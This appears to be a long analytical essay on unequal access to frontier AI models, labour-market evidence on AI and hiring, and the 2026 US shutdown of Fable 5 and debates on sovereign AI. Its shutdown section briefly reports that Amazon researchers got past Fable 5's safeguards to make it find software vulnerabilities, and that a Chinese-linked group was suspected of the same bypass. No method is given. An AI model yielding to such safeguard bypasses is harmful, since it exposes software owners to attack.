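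Anthropic could directly test whether a better model widens the gap between people by giving 400 freelancers a Max plan for a year, switching off Fable for a random half of them, and comparing the two groups' earnings. At list price the subscriptions would cost $480,000, less than half a percent of the credits the company committed to Project Glasswing.

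## Surveys and statistics: who uses advanced AI and who is losing work

Until someone runs a trial like that, the evidence about real workers must come from surveys, usage records and payrolls. Nearly half of American employees rarely or never use AI at work, so most of the gap in access is between people with some AI and people with none. Total employment has held up, but companies have hired fewer young people for jobs that AI can partly do. That trend began well before Fable 5 came out.

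### How many people use any AI

Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% used it daily. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reported Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

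The two surveys can both be right. The Census figure mostly reflects small firms, because it counts a corner shop and a national bank as one business each. Employees may also use a chatbot at a company that has never bought one. Neither figure is a good measure of use of the best models, because someone who asked a free chatbot to reword a few emails counts as a user.

Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people in each country who used any generative AI product during a given period. It bases the estimates on data that its own software sends back, adjusted for differences such as the mix of devices and operating systems. The figures for 2025 come from Microsoft's report on the second half of that year, and those for early 2026 come from its first-quarter report. The Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) reported the second-quarter results.

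| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft calls this a widening divide. The gap has grown in percentage points, but the ratio has hardly changed, so use is growing at about the same proportional rate in both groups of countries. At its recent pace, the South would need more than two years to reach the share the North had in early 2025, which puts it over three years behind. Cheaper Claude models caught up with Fable in six to ten weeks. Fable's price can't explain the longer lag, because the figures also count people who use free chatbots.

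Having leading AI labs doesn't guarantee that a country will have high use either. The US ranked 21st, at 33.0%, while the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reported 73.3% for the United Arab Emirates.

### Who uses the strongest models

Much less is public about who uses the best models. The closest source is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. The March 2026 report found that in February, when Opus was Anthropic's top tier, it accounted for 51% of paying subscribers' use of the Claude app. The June 2026 report found that Opus accounted for 54% of Claude Code sessions, but only 10% of conversations in ordinary chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks.

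The 10% is probably so low because it includes people on the Free plan, who can't use Opus. If paying users still chose Opus half the time, they accounted for only about a fifth of those conversations, and most of the rest came from people with no access to the best model. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different months.

People also use stronger models more for better-paid work. In the March report, Opus's share of use was 1.5 percentage points higher in the app and 2.8 points higher through the API for each extra $10 in a task's hourly wage. In the June report, conversations about work from the best-paid third of occupations typically used twice as many tokens as those about work from the worst-paid third. But Anthropic infers the occupation from the task, so these figures don't show what users earn. For example, a shopkeeper who drafts an advertising plan may count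 as a marketing manager.

Anthropic's January 2026 report found that income explains much of the difference in Claude use between countries. The gap between countries has grown slightly. After adjusting for population, the 20 countries that use Claude most accounted for 48% of use in February, up from 45%. The gap between US states has narrowed, and the top five states' share fell from 30% to 24% in six months. Anthropic now expects the states to reach roughly equal use in five to nine years, up from its earlier estimate of two to five.

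Starting early may bring a small advantage. Conversations with Claude were about 4 percentage points more likely to succeed when the user had signed up at least six months earlier, even after Anthropic controlled for the task, model and country. But Claude itself judged which conversations succeeded, and people who got poor results may have quit before six months.

All of these data predate Fable 5. They also describe conversations rather than customers, so they can't show how many low-paid people have a Max plan or how much small companies spend on metered use. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges the wider problem that data on real use is "concentrated in a handful of labs". Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies but collected the data for them. It could publish Fable use by plan, country and customer size without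 revealing anyone's conversations, which would settle more of the argument about access than another survey of who has tried a chatbot.

### The missing jobs and the unemployment rate

Two findings from 2026 seem to conflict on whether AI is already putting people out of work. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) described a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary. The report found that the US had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. In July, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that the company's research did not show a "significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market".

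The Burning Glass report projected white-collar employment forward from its 2005–2019 growth trend. If that trend had continued, there would now be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, but there are about 31.9 million. Nearly half the gap comes from a fall of roughly 700,000 jobs since April 2023, and the remainder is growth that did not happen. Over the same period, the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

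The size of the gap depends heavily on which years set the trend. Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, used 2015 to 2019 in *Three Million Missing Jobs* and got a gap about twice as large. Employment in these industries grew by 1.9% a year in that period. Comparing employment with a trend also doesn't show what caused the gap, and the November report lists higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible contributors.

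McCrory instead compared people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude's users automate with people in less exposed jobs. He found that unemployment in the first group had not worsened relative to the second (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). This comparison is less distorted by interest rates and other shocks, as long as they affect both groups about equally.

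| | Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US | McCrory |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Number of white-collar jobs | Unemployment among workers |
| Comparison | The 2005–19 trend | People in jobs less exposed to AI |
| Result | 1.5 million jobs missing | No relative rise in exposed jobs |
| Main weakness | Counts every cause of slow growth | Misses people who never got a first job |

McCrory's method misses the problem that the Burning Glass report finds: "The missing workers aren't being laid off. They're not being hired in the first ..." US statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never worked doesn't raise the unemployment rate of any occupation. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but took a job in a restaurant isn't counted as unemployed.

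The numbers are also small relative to the whole economy. If all 1.5 million people had become unemployed, the US unemployment rate would have risen by less than one percentage point. The rate was 4.2% in June and 4.0% in November, when payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). When unemployment is low but employers are hiring almost no one, it is hard to find a first job, even though people who already have jobs are comfortable.

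Anthropic benefits from a finding that its product isn't destroying jobs. But McCrory's conclusion was awkward for his chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. McCrory doesn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by July 2027.

### Fewer first jobs

Payroll records can show hiring directly. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month, up to June 2026. Like McCrory, they found no widespread job losses, but they did find a large gap among workers aged 22 to 25.

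In the 40% of occupations most exposed to AI, employment of young workers fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while in other occupations it grew by about 10%. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

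Companies hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, but those already in such jobs were no more likely than before to leave or lose them. The declines in employment were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use Claude to do a task for them. Employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it to help with their own work. A general slump in office hiring wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

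It is still uncertain how much of the gap AI caused. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap between the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and the fifth least exposed shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. With further controls for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points, which could be due to chance. Controlling for college graduates may remove part of the real effect, because AI is particularly good at what people learn in college. But some of the trends began before ChatGPT was released, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data, which over-represent large firms.

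*Graduating into Disruption*, a Census Bureau working paper by Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), found that among graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%. Part of the drop in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying industries. Orr and colleagues rated each degree by the jobs its graduates took before AI spread, so the rating doesn't depend on who avoided those jobs afterwards.

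In *Class of 2026*, the Economic Policy Institute disputes that exposure to AI is behind the weak job market for young graduates. It notes that the share of recent graduates in jobs that don't require a degree has risen only slightly in three years and was higher as late as 2017. This is a good reason not to treat the present market as uniquely bad, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because an average over all graduates can hide a worsening job market for those who studied, say, programming.

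*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes a company where everyone has excellent access to AI. By August, Anthropic's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Junior positions made up a smaller share of its technical openings than before, and hiring managers put more weight on judgment and autonomy. Few companies resemble Anthropic, but if others follow it, a graduate's own subscription won't help much, because an employer can give the same model to a senior engineer instead of hiring a junior one.

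### What has happened to pay

Low-paid workers may be losing wages to AI rather than jobs. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They estimate that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in occupations with heavy Claude use, with no detectable effect on employment. The effect was 10.7% for the worst-paid quarter of workers, while the highest earners had no significant loss. They estimate the total loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

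That would be close to an underclass forming at the bottom of the labour market, but it conflicts with the payroll study, in which companies adjusted hiring rather than base pay. Edlich and Slok's result may also partly reflect the pandemic. Wages rose unusually fast afterwards in jobs like restaurant work, where people rarely use Claude, which would make low-paid office workers' wages look worse by comparison. For now, the evidence on hiring is stronger than the evidence on pay.

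### What economists, workers and the public expect

The economists in Kevin Bryan's survey, which came up in the debate over Jasmine Sun's essay, expected most adults to stay in the labour force even if AI progressed extremely fast. Anthropic's economists reached a similar view in *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, which models the US economy in 2030. In its model, unemployment stays within its historical range even if AI doubles economic growth. Knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer only in scenarios where the economy grows faster than it ever has on record and society as a whole is far richer.

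A McKinsey forecast is more worrying for low earners. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect the US to create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces, but estimate that about 11 million workers may have to change occupation. More than 70% of the decline in employment is in the lowest-paid 40% of the labour market, while about 60% of the growth is in the highest-paid 40%. Only about one in seven of the workers who have to change occupation could do so with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of the growing jobs require some credential. A cheaper Claude plan might help someone study for a credential, but they would still have to earn it.

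The Financial Times analysed the underclass theory in August, and the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) published the analysis in Arabic under a headline about whether AI is creating a class that will be "poor forever". The article describes the views of people in tech companies as speculation and the labour market data as inconclusive. According to the article, a permanent underclass isn't imminent, but there is some uncomfortable truth in the idea. In a study of patents from the early 2000s, workers got 30 cents of each dollar of value that a new invention added, and the other 70 went to profits. Most of the workers' share went to people who were already well paid.

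The article suggests that a divide could last because low-paid workers, who already invest less in their skills, would have even less reason to do so if AI made those skills less valuable. A fall in parents' pay can also hold back their children's development and so carry the loss into the next generation. This explanation has little to do with access to models. It doesn't require full automation either, which makes it more plausible in the near term than the capital theory, but it would take decades to confirm.

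In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, published in Anthropic's June report, over a third thought AI would be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Early-career workers worried most about losing their jobs. The people who delegated the most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, perhaps because people keep delegating when it goes well for them. About 30% of the respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, so the survey is a poor guide to what everyone else thinks.

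Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) found that 39% of US adults thought AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of the company's staff who responded. This difference may be one reason the underclass joke started in Silicon Valley.

### How long it takes to see a permanent loss

Fable 5 had been public for less than six months by 5 December, including 18 days offline, and the payroll data end in the month of its release. Its price and guardrails therefore can't have caused the shortfall in young people's employment, and nobody can yet tell whether Fable has made it worse.

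Economists measure mobility over much longer periods. CBS News' *Nearly 1 in 4 white-collar workers is stuck in a mid-career stall* reported on a study, also from the Burning Glass Institute, that counts a career as stalled after five years without a promotion or a meaningful raise. By that definition, Fable 5 couldn't have stalled anyone's career before June 2031. The study followed 1.3 million people over 25 years and found that 24.2% of mid-career professionals had stalled, so stalls were common long before AI could have caused them.

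Americans who graduated into a large recession between 1974 and 2011 earned roughly 10% less in their first year, not far from the 13% loss for the most AI-exposed graduates now. Most of the recession graduates' loss faded within seven years. Today's graduates may not recover as well, because companies start hiring again when a recession ends, whereas AI will still be able to do entry-level work in 2033.

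The ADP records should give an early answer on whether people who missed out on a first job catch up later. Someone who was 23 and looking for a first job in mid-2023 was 26 by June 2026 and had moved into the 26-to-30 age group. In that group, employment in the most exposed occupations is only 5 to 7 percentage points behind the least exposed, compared with 18 to 19 points for people aged 22 to 25. Some of the people who missed out at 23 may have been hired into exposed occupations later, but many of the 26-to-30-year-olds got their first jobs before hiring slowed. If the gap in the older group grows over the next three years as these earlier hires age out of it, the late starters are not catching up.

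## The June shutdown and countries without frontier models

On 12 June 2026, three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off worldwide that evening. Fable 5 stayed off for 18 days. For a while, the debate shifted from who could afford the best model to which governments could cut off access to it.

### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

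On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told senior US officials that its researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made the model identify software vulnerabilities. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also called officials that night and the next morning. It is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative or at the government's request (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026).

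Events moved quickly on 12 June (times are US Eastern):

- Early in the day: Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, without success.
- 1 p.m.: The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company.
- 5:21 p.m.: Anthropic receives a letter from the Commerce Department.
- About 10 p.m.: Users lose Fable 5.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The order also covered foreigners living in the US, including Anthropic's own employees.

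An email address and a payment card don't establish a user's nationality, and Anthropic later explained that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It therefore suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The government may have wanted a total shutdown. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had issued the order reluctantly after he refused. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) found it plausible that officials wanted to block Fable 5 for Americans too and used export controls to do it. If so, foreign users lost the model because of a domestic dispute.

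### Whether the order was justified

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It said that other public models could do what Amazon had made Fable 5 do, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It later reported that weaker models, including China's freely available Kimi K2.7, had reproduced the results.

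Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to drop the controls.

Officials objected to Anthropic's attitude as well as to the finding. A source familiar with their thinking said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as an isolated case. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the same bypass, but it was unclear what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

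On the published evidence, the order looks disproportionate. The government lifted it in under three weeks, after Anthropic trained one new classifier. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed later that summer showed that the general worry about these models was more reasonable. But those happened during tests by Anthropic and by a British government body, so a ban on foreign customers would have done little to prevent them.

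The legal basis was also doubtful. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that people who use Fable 5 send prompts and get answers but never receive the model, because its weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers. In 2016 the Commerce Department itself said that potential access to a technology doesn't count as its release.

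According to the essay, the rules exempt compiled software from deemed exports even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct its source code. The essay uses this exemption to counter a point the department could argue, that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities through its answers. It also describes as odd the letter's restriction on people from every country outside the US, since the rule the letter cited is about military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China.

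A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The government dropped the controls a week later, which made the lawsuit much less urgent. Anthropic had obeyed within hours, so the order worked whether or not it was lawful.

Anthropic doesn't dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model. It wants a law that sets out a transparent and fair process for doing so. Such a law would at least let foreign users see the rules, but it would still be an American law.

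### How access came back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US institutions. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number at more than 100, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with stricter cybersecurity safeguards.

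In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The company also promised US officials earlier access to its most advanced models and computing power for their own research. Its published commitments don't include warning foreign customers before another cut-off.

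In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the settlement an uneasy truce and noted that the government could still turn the models off again.

Other American companies face the same risk. An official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, though a public version followed within weeks.

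### What the Philippine column argued

On 19 June, while both models were still off, the Philippine news site INQUIRER.net published *Why Claude Fable should have us thinking about AI Sovereignty* (2026), a column prompted by the withdrawal. The columnist didn't mention Fable 5's price or an underclass.

The columnist had used Fable 5 during its few days online and didn't much miss it. People who used other chatbots had lost nothing, and most Claude users could go back to Opus because Fable 5 hadn't been available long enough for anyone to build their work around it.

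In this account, the danger was unstable American policy. In early 2025 Vice President JD Vance had attacked AI regulation, and the administration often spoke of American "dominance" in AI. By June 2026 it was asking companies to submit their models for review, and then blocked two of them. An individual could ignore this, but anyone who ran a company on AI or wanted to use it in government services had reason to worry that politics could interrupt what used to be an ordinary purchase. The column quoted the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who predicted that the uncertainty would push other countries towards "sovereign AI" and even Chinese models.

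The columnist did not want the Philippines to turn to China, because of current tensions and the vulnerabilities that Chinese technology might create. The alternative was AI that the country controlled and that reflected its own culture and values. The usual objection is that the Philippines can't afford to compete with the US and China. The columnist accepted the limits but replied that the objection assumes everyone has to build AI as those two countries do. The column suggested another way:

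- Make low environmental impact central to any AI the country builds.
- Have the government deploy small models for specific uses, which might also inspire startups, and leave frontier models alone.
- Develop the models in consultation with the communities that will use them.

The columnist had recently taken a training course on South Korean approaches to AI policy, which taught that a country first has to believe it can change. They admitted this might sound naive and called the column a cursory introduction.

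The part about ordinary users is well supported. In an article published the same day, AI Frontiers expected only modest economic harm to Europe because other models could do most of the same work. Some British accounts made the loss sound worse. The Next Web reported in *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* that hospitals, banks and government researchers had integrated Fable 5 into their work and lost it without warning. Some may have started to integrate it, but they'd had access for only three days, so few could have come to depend on it.

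The organisations that had used Mythos for defence since spring probably lost more. They still had Opus, but much of their work needed the stronger model or the lifted safeguards.

### How other governments responded

The British government asked for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web. British users regained access no sooner than anyone else, even though Britain is a close US ally and its AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release.

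In the House of Lords on 16 June, a minister pointed to £1.6 billion for British AI. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists £500 million for a fund that invests in AI companies and £1.1 billion for a hardware plan, both of which predate the shutdown. The minister said sovereignty meant supplying technologies "that no one else can do without", so the plan is to gain leverage, chiefly through new kinds of chips. Soon afterwards, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK said it would design a British frontier model.

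Britain's spending shows how hard it is to leave American suppliers. The public fund has invested in Ineffable Intelligence, a British AI lab, which then chose Google's cloud to develop its models. Chandler (2026) reported that deal in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* and quoted Mark Boost, who said 90% of the government's cloud spending goes to large American providers. Boost runs a British competitor, so he has a commercial interest in making this claim.

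The European Commission said that it was assessing the effects and that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). EU and US officials discussed a "trusted partner" scheme, but Washington had made no commitments by 22 June. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control.

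Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, argued that Europe was "better off without these models" because of their security risks. But going without them wouldn't stop an attacker elsewhere from using similar models against European systems.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned against relying on a single provider for critical infrastructure. The G7 summit that week produced little. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* says leaders met Trump and Amodei there but did not discuss the order. In Australia, the commentator Jamie Morse argued in *Australia must strategically develop sovereign AI capabilities* that markets and partnerships no longer guarantee access and that the country should decide where independence matters most.

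The largest later announcement came from the EU. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (November 2026) reported that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen plans seven AI "gigafactories" (large computing centres) for about €30 billion. She said Europe needs at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty. The gigafactory plan predates the shutdown, and AI Frontiers wrote in June that the EU had already scaled it down once. The centres would help European companies train and run models, but they wouldn't give Europe a frontier model by themselves, and they need mostly American-designed chips.

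### Four ways to depend less on Washington

A country that wants to use AI without fear of a cut-off has four main options, and it can combine them.

| Strategy | Cost | Capability | Exposure to a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a frontier model | About $500 billion over four years, shared between allies | As good as the best, if it succeeds | High during construction, much lower afterwards |
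| Negotiate access | The price of use, plus something the US wants | The best available | Depends on the US keeping its word |
| Use open-weight models | No charge for most downloads, but hardware and staff to run them | Months behind the frontier | Nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy, but new versions may stop |
| Build small local models | Perhaps millions per model | Good only at the tasks they are built for | Low, if they run on local machines |

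#### A frontier model of one's own

Anton Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, put a price on the most ambitious option. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks no single country outside the US and China could do it. He suggests the EU, Canada and Australia as founders, with Britain, Japan and South Korea welcome later. He admits the numbers could be far off, but they add up to roughly the total he gives:

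| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 million advanced chips and the data centres to hold them | $275–300 billion |
| Keeping voters and industries on side, for example with cheaper power | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Renting computing power until the data centres are ready | $25 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Paying for foreign AI agents at the start | $3 billion |
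| Total | $486–511 billion |

Europe's €30 billion for gigafactories would cover little more than a tenth of the amount in the first row. Leicht later said he expected the total to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, so by his estimate it is already around $600 billion.

Besides money, the project would need American chips and, at first, American coding agents, and Washington could block both. A government that fears foreigners using Fable 5 is unlikely to help them build their own model. Leicht proposes that the allies threaten to withhold things the US needs, such as the Dutch machines that print advanced chips. If everything went well, the allies might have a frontier model after two years, but they would be more exposed to American pressure in the meantime.

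Lord Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, proposed something much cheaper. He advises the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, and said it could lead the training of a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". A model at that price could follow British law and use British data, but nothing suggests it could match Fable.

Leicht rejects this kind of compromise. He argues that if the US restricts access to frontier models, a model some months behind won't make up for the loss, and if it doesn't, countries may as well import. He overlooks the June shutdown, when the US cut off one company's best models for less than three weeks. A slightly worse model would let people keep working through an interruption like that, but it wouldn't help much if the cut-off lasted for years and frontier models kept improving.

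Leicht doesn't expect any treasury to pay for the full project. Replying in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj called the essay the best thing written on the subject but worried that it could become "a case for doing nothing".

#### A deal with Washington

*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), published four months before the shutdown, concluded that almost no country can control everything AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips, data and skilled people. It recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country works out what it depends on at each level, fixes what it can, spreads the rest over several suppliers and uses technical standards that make switching easier. Brookings co-published the report and receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which would probably gain if countries kept buying from abroad. But the main finding is hard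 to dispute, since even the US doesn't make all its own AI hardware.

Ren Ito (2026), in *Access, not ownership, key to AI sovereignty outside US*, also thinks countries should stop trying to own a model. Leads in AI disappear within months, so Ito wants organisations to learn to test many models and switch between them instead. If they can switch easily, a foreign government gains very little by cutting off one model. Ito co-founded the Japanese AI company Sakana AI, and so has an interest in which kind of AI business countries support.

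Switching models would have worked well in June, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed available everywhere. It would work much less well if the US restricted every American model above a certain level, as officials hinted it might. The US government can stop Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so a company that has contracts with all three still needs at least one model that comes from another country or runs on its own machines.

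Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based partly on a workshop held during the shutdown, considers a more formal bargain. The US would guarantee access to frontier AI, and the other country would make commitments on safety and security. The memo lists several problems:

- Many countries don't see the US as a reliable long-term partner.
- The bargain works best for countries with something the US wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy.
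- Warnings about catastrophic risk don't carry much weight in places with more urgent economic problems.

A country's leverage may also work only once, because suppliers will look for alternatives after the first threat. And leverage can't deter a government that isn't thinking about the country that has it. Leicht argues that Washington didn't seriously consider its allies at all in June. This may explain why having one of the world's best AI testing institutes didn't help Britain.

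A deal looks even harder for the Philippines, which Tanner and colleagues don't identify as a leader in any part of the AI supply chain. The memo says it is unclear what leverage such countries have.

#### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models offer the cheapest protection for general use. A copy on a Philippine server would keep working whatever happened in Washington or Beijing. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on the routine security work in Amazon's report, which suggests that such a copy could do more than people assume. RUSI says open models have come close to the frontier on some cybersecurity tests, though closed models remain better at the most difficult attacks.

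Most of the strongest open models are Chinese. Running one locally keeps a user's data away from its developer, but the user still can't easily tell what the developer trained the model to say or leave out. Chinese companies could also stop publishing new versions. In June the US was considering whether to blacklist DeepSeek and other Chinese AI companies, so a business that chose a Chinese model to escape American politics might face objections from its American customers.

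The columnist and Lord Tarassenko ruled out relying on China, but RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. That seems a reasonable compromise for a small country, as long as it checks the model carefully and keeps its own copy.

#### Whether small models would fill the gap

The column's small models would not replace Fable 5 or Mythos 5. People used Fable 5 for long programming and research jobs that even Opus couldn't always do, and defenders used Mythos to find flaws in complicated software. A model built to answer farmers' questions in Cebuano, a language spoken in the central and southern Philippines, would not do either kind of work.

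A small model run locally would still be useful in a worse cut-off. The June order did not cover Opus, so the columnist could go back to it, but Opus is also an American model and another order could include it. A health ministry that had built a patient helpline on Opus would then lose the helpline, while one that had built it on a small model in its own data centre could keep it running. Small models therefore protect the services that don't need a frontier model, which are probably the majority in most governments.

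Stanford FSI makes a similar distinction between work for which "good enough" AI will do and work that needs the frontier, and says countries have often failed to decide which work belongs in each group. The column does not address this decision. A ministry would have to go through its services one by one to decide which need the best model. Small models could not serve as a backup for the few that do, though a large open-weight model would come closer.

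The column's proposals have other merits. Communities may get tools that suit them better than Claude does, and small models use less energy. The proposals could also build on regional work such as SEA-LION, a model project for Southeast Asia. But Stanford FSI warns that many national AI plans lack clear funding and technical expertise, and the column doesn't discuss either problem.

### The risks without the benefits

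In an interview with Tom Reed on the day the column appeared, Leicht said he expects that, by default, countries without frontier models will suffer the disruption and attacks that powerful AI makes possible, but get little of the money and have no say over the models.

The June shutdown was a small example of what can happen to countries without frontier models. Foreign organisations that had joined Glasswing to protect themselves lost access to the model while their software still had flaws. US institutions regained access first.

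Leicht's larger fear is that if American companies always get new AI a few months earlier, they could patent inventions first and use the results to improve the next ones. He concedes that a few months' lead may matter little now, because a new product can take two years to come off the production line. As with the two design firms, a steady delay does lasting harm only if the leader can keep the gains from being first, or if progress keeps speeding up.

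He would rather countries own something that stays scarce when intelligence is cheap. An AI may design a drug, but somebody still has to test it on patients and manufacture it. That advice suits Germany or South Korea, which already have the laboratories and factories, better than it suits the Philippines.

### Why paying more would not have helped

The shutdown shows that a foreign government can cut off access to an AI model no matter how much users pay. One case isn't enough to estimate how often that will happen or how long the next cut-off would last. AI Frontiers predicted during the shutdown that access would probably return, and it did. Still, Fable was unavailable for 18 of its first 180 days, or 10% of the time. Some users, such as novelists, can put up with that, but a hospital would need a backup.

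A gap between rich and poor users is different because someone who can't afford Fable today may be able to after a price cut, a pay rise or the release of a cheaper model. None of those would have helped on 13 June, when students in Manila, banks in London and billionaires in California had all lost access to Fable 5. For 18 days, richer users could not get a better public model than poorer ones.

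If Anthropic had been able to check passports, access under the order would have depended on nationality. An American student with a $20 plan could have kept Fable 5 while a French investment bank lost it. When Mythos 5 was partially restored, access depended on employer instead, since the approved US institutions could also give access to their foreign staff. A Filipino engineer at one of those institutions could use Mythos 5 in the last days of June, but the Philippine government could not buy it.

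Wealth matters more when countries prepare for the next cut-off. Britain can spend £1.6 billion on its own AI industry and the EU can plan €30 billion of computing centres, though neither amount would pay for a frontier model. Poorer countries are just as exposed to a decision in Washington and have much less to spend on alternatives, so a long cut-off would probably hurt them more.
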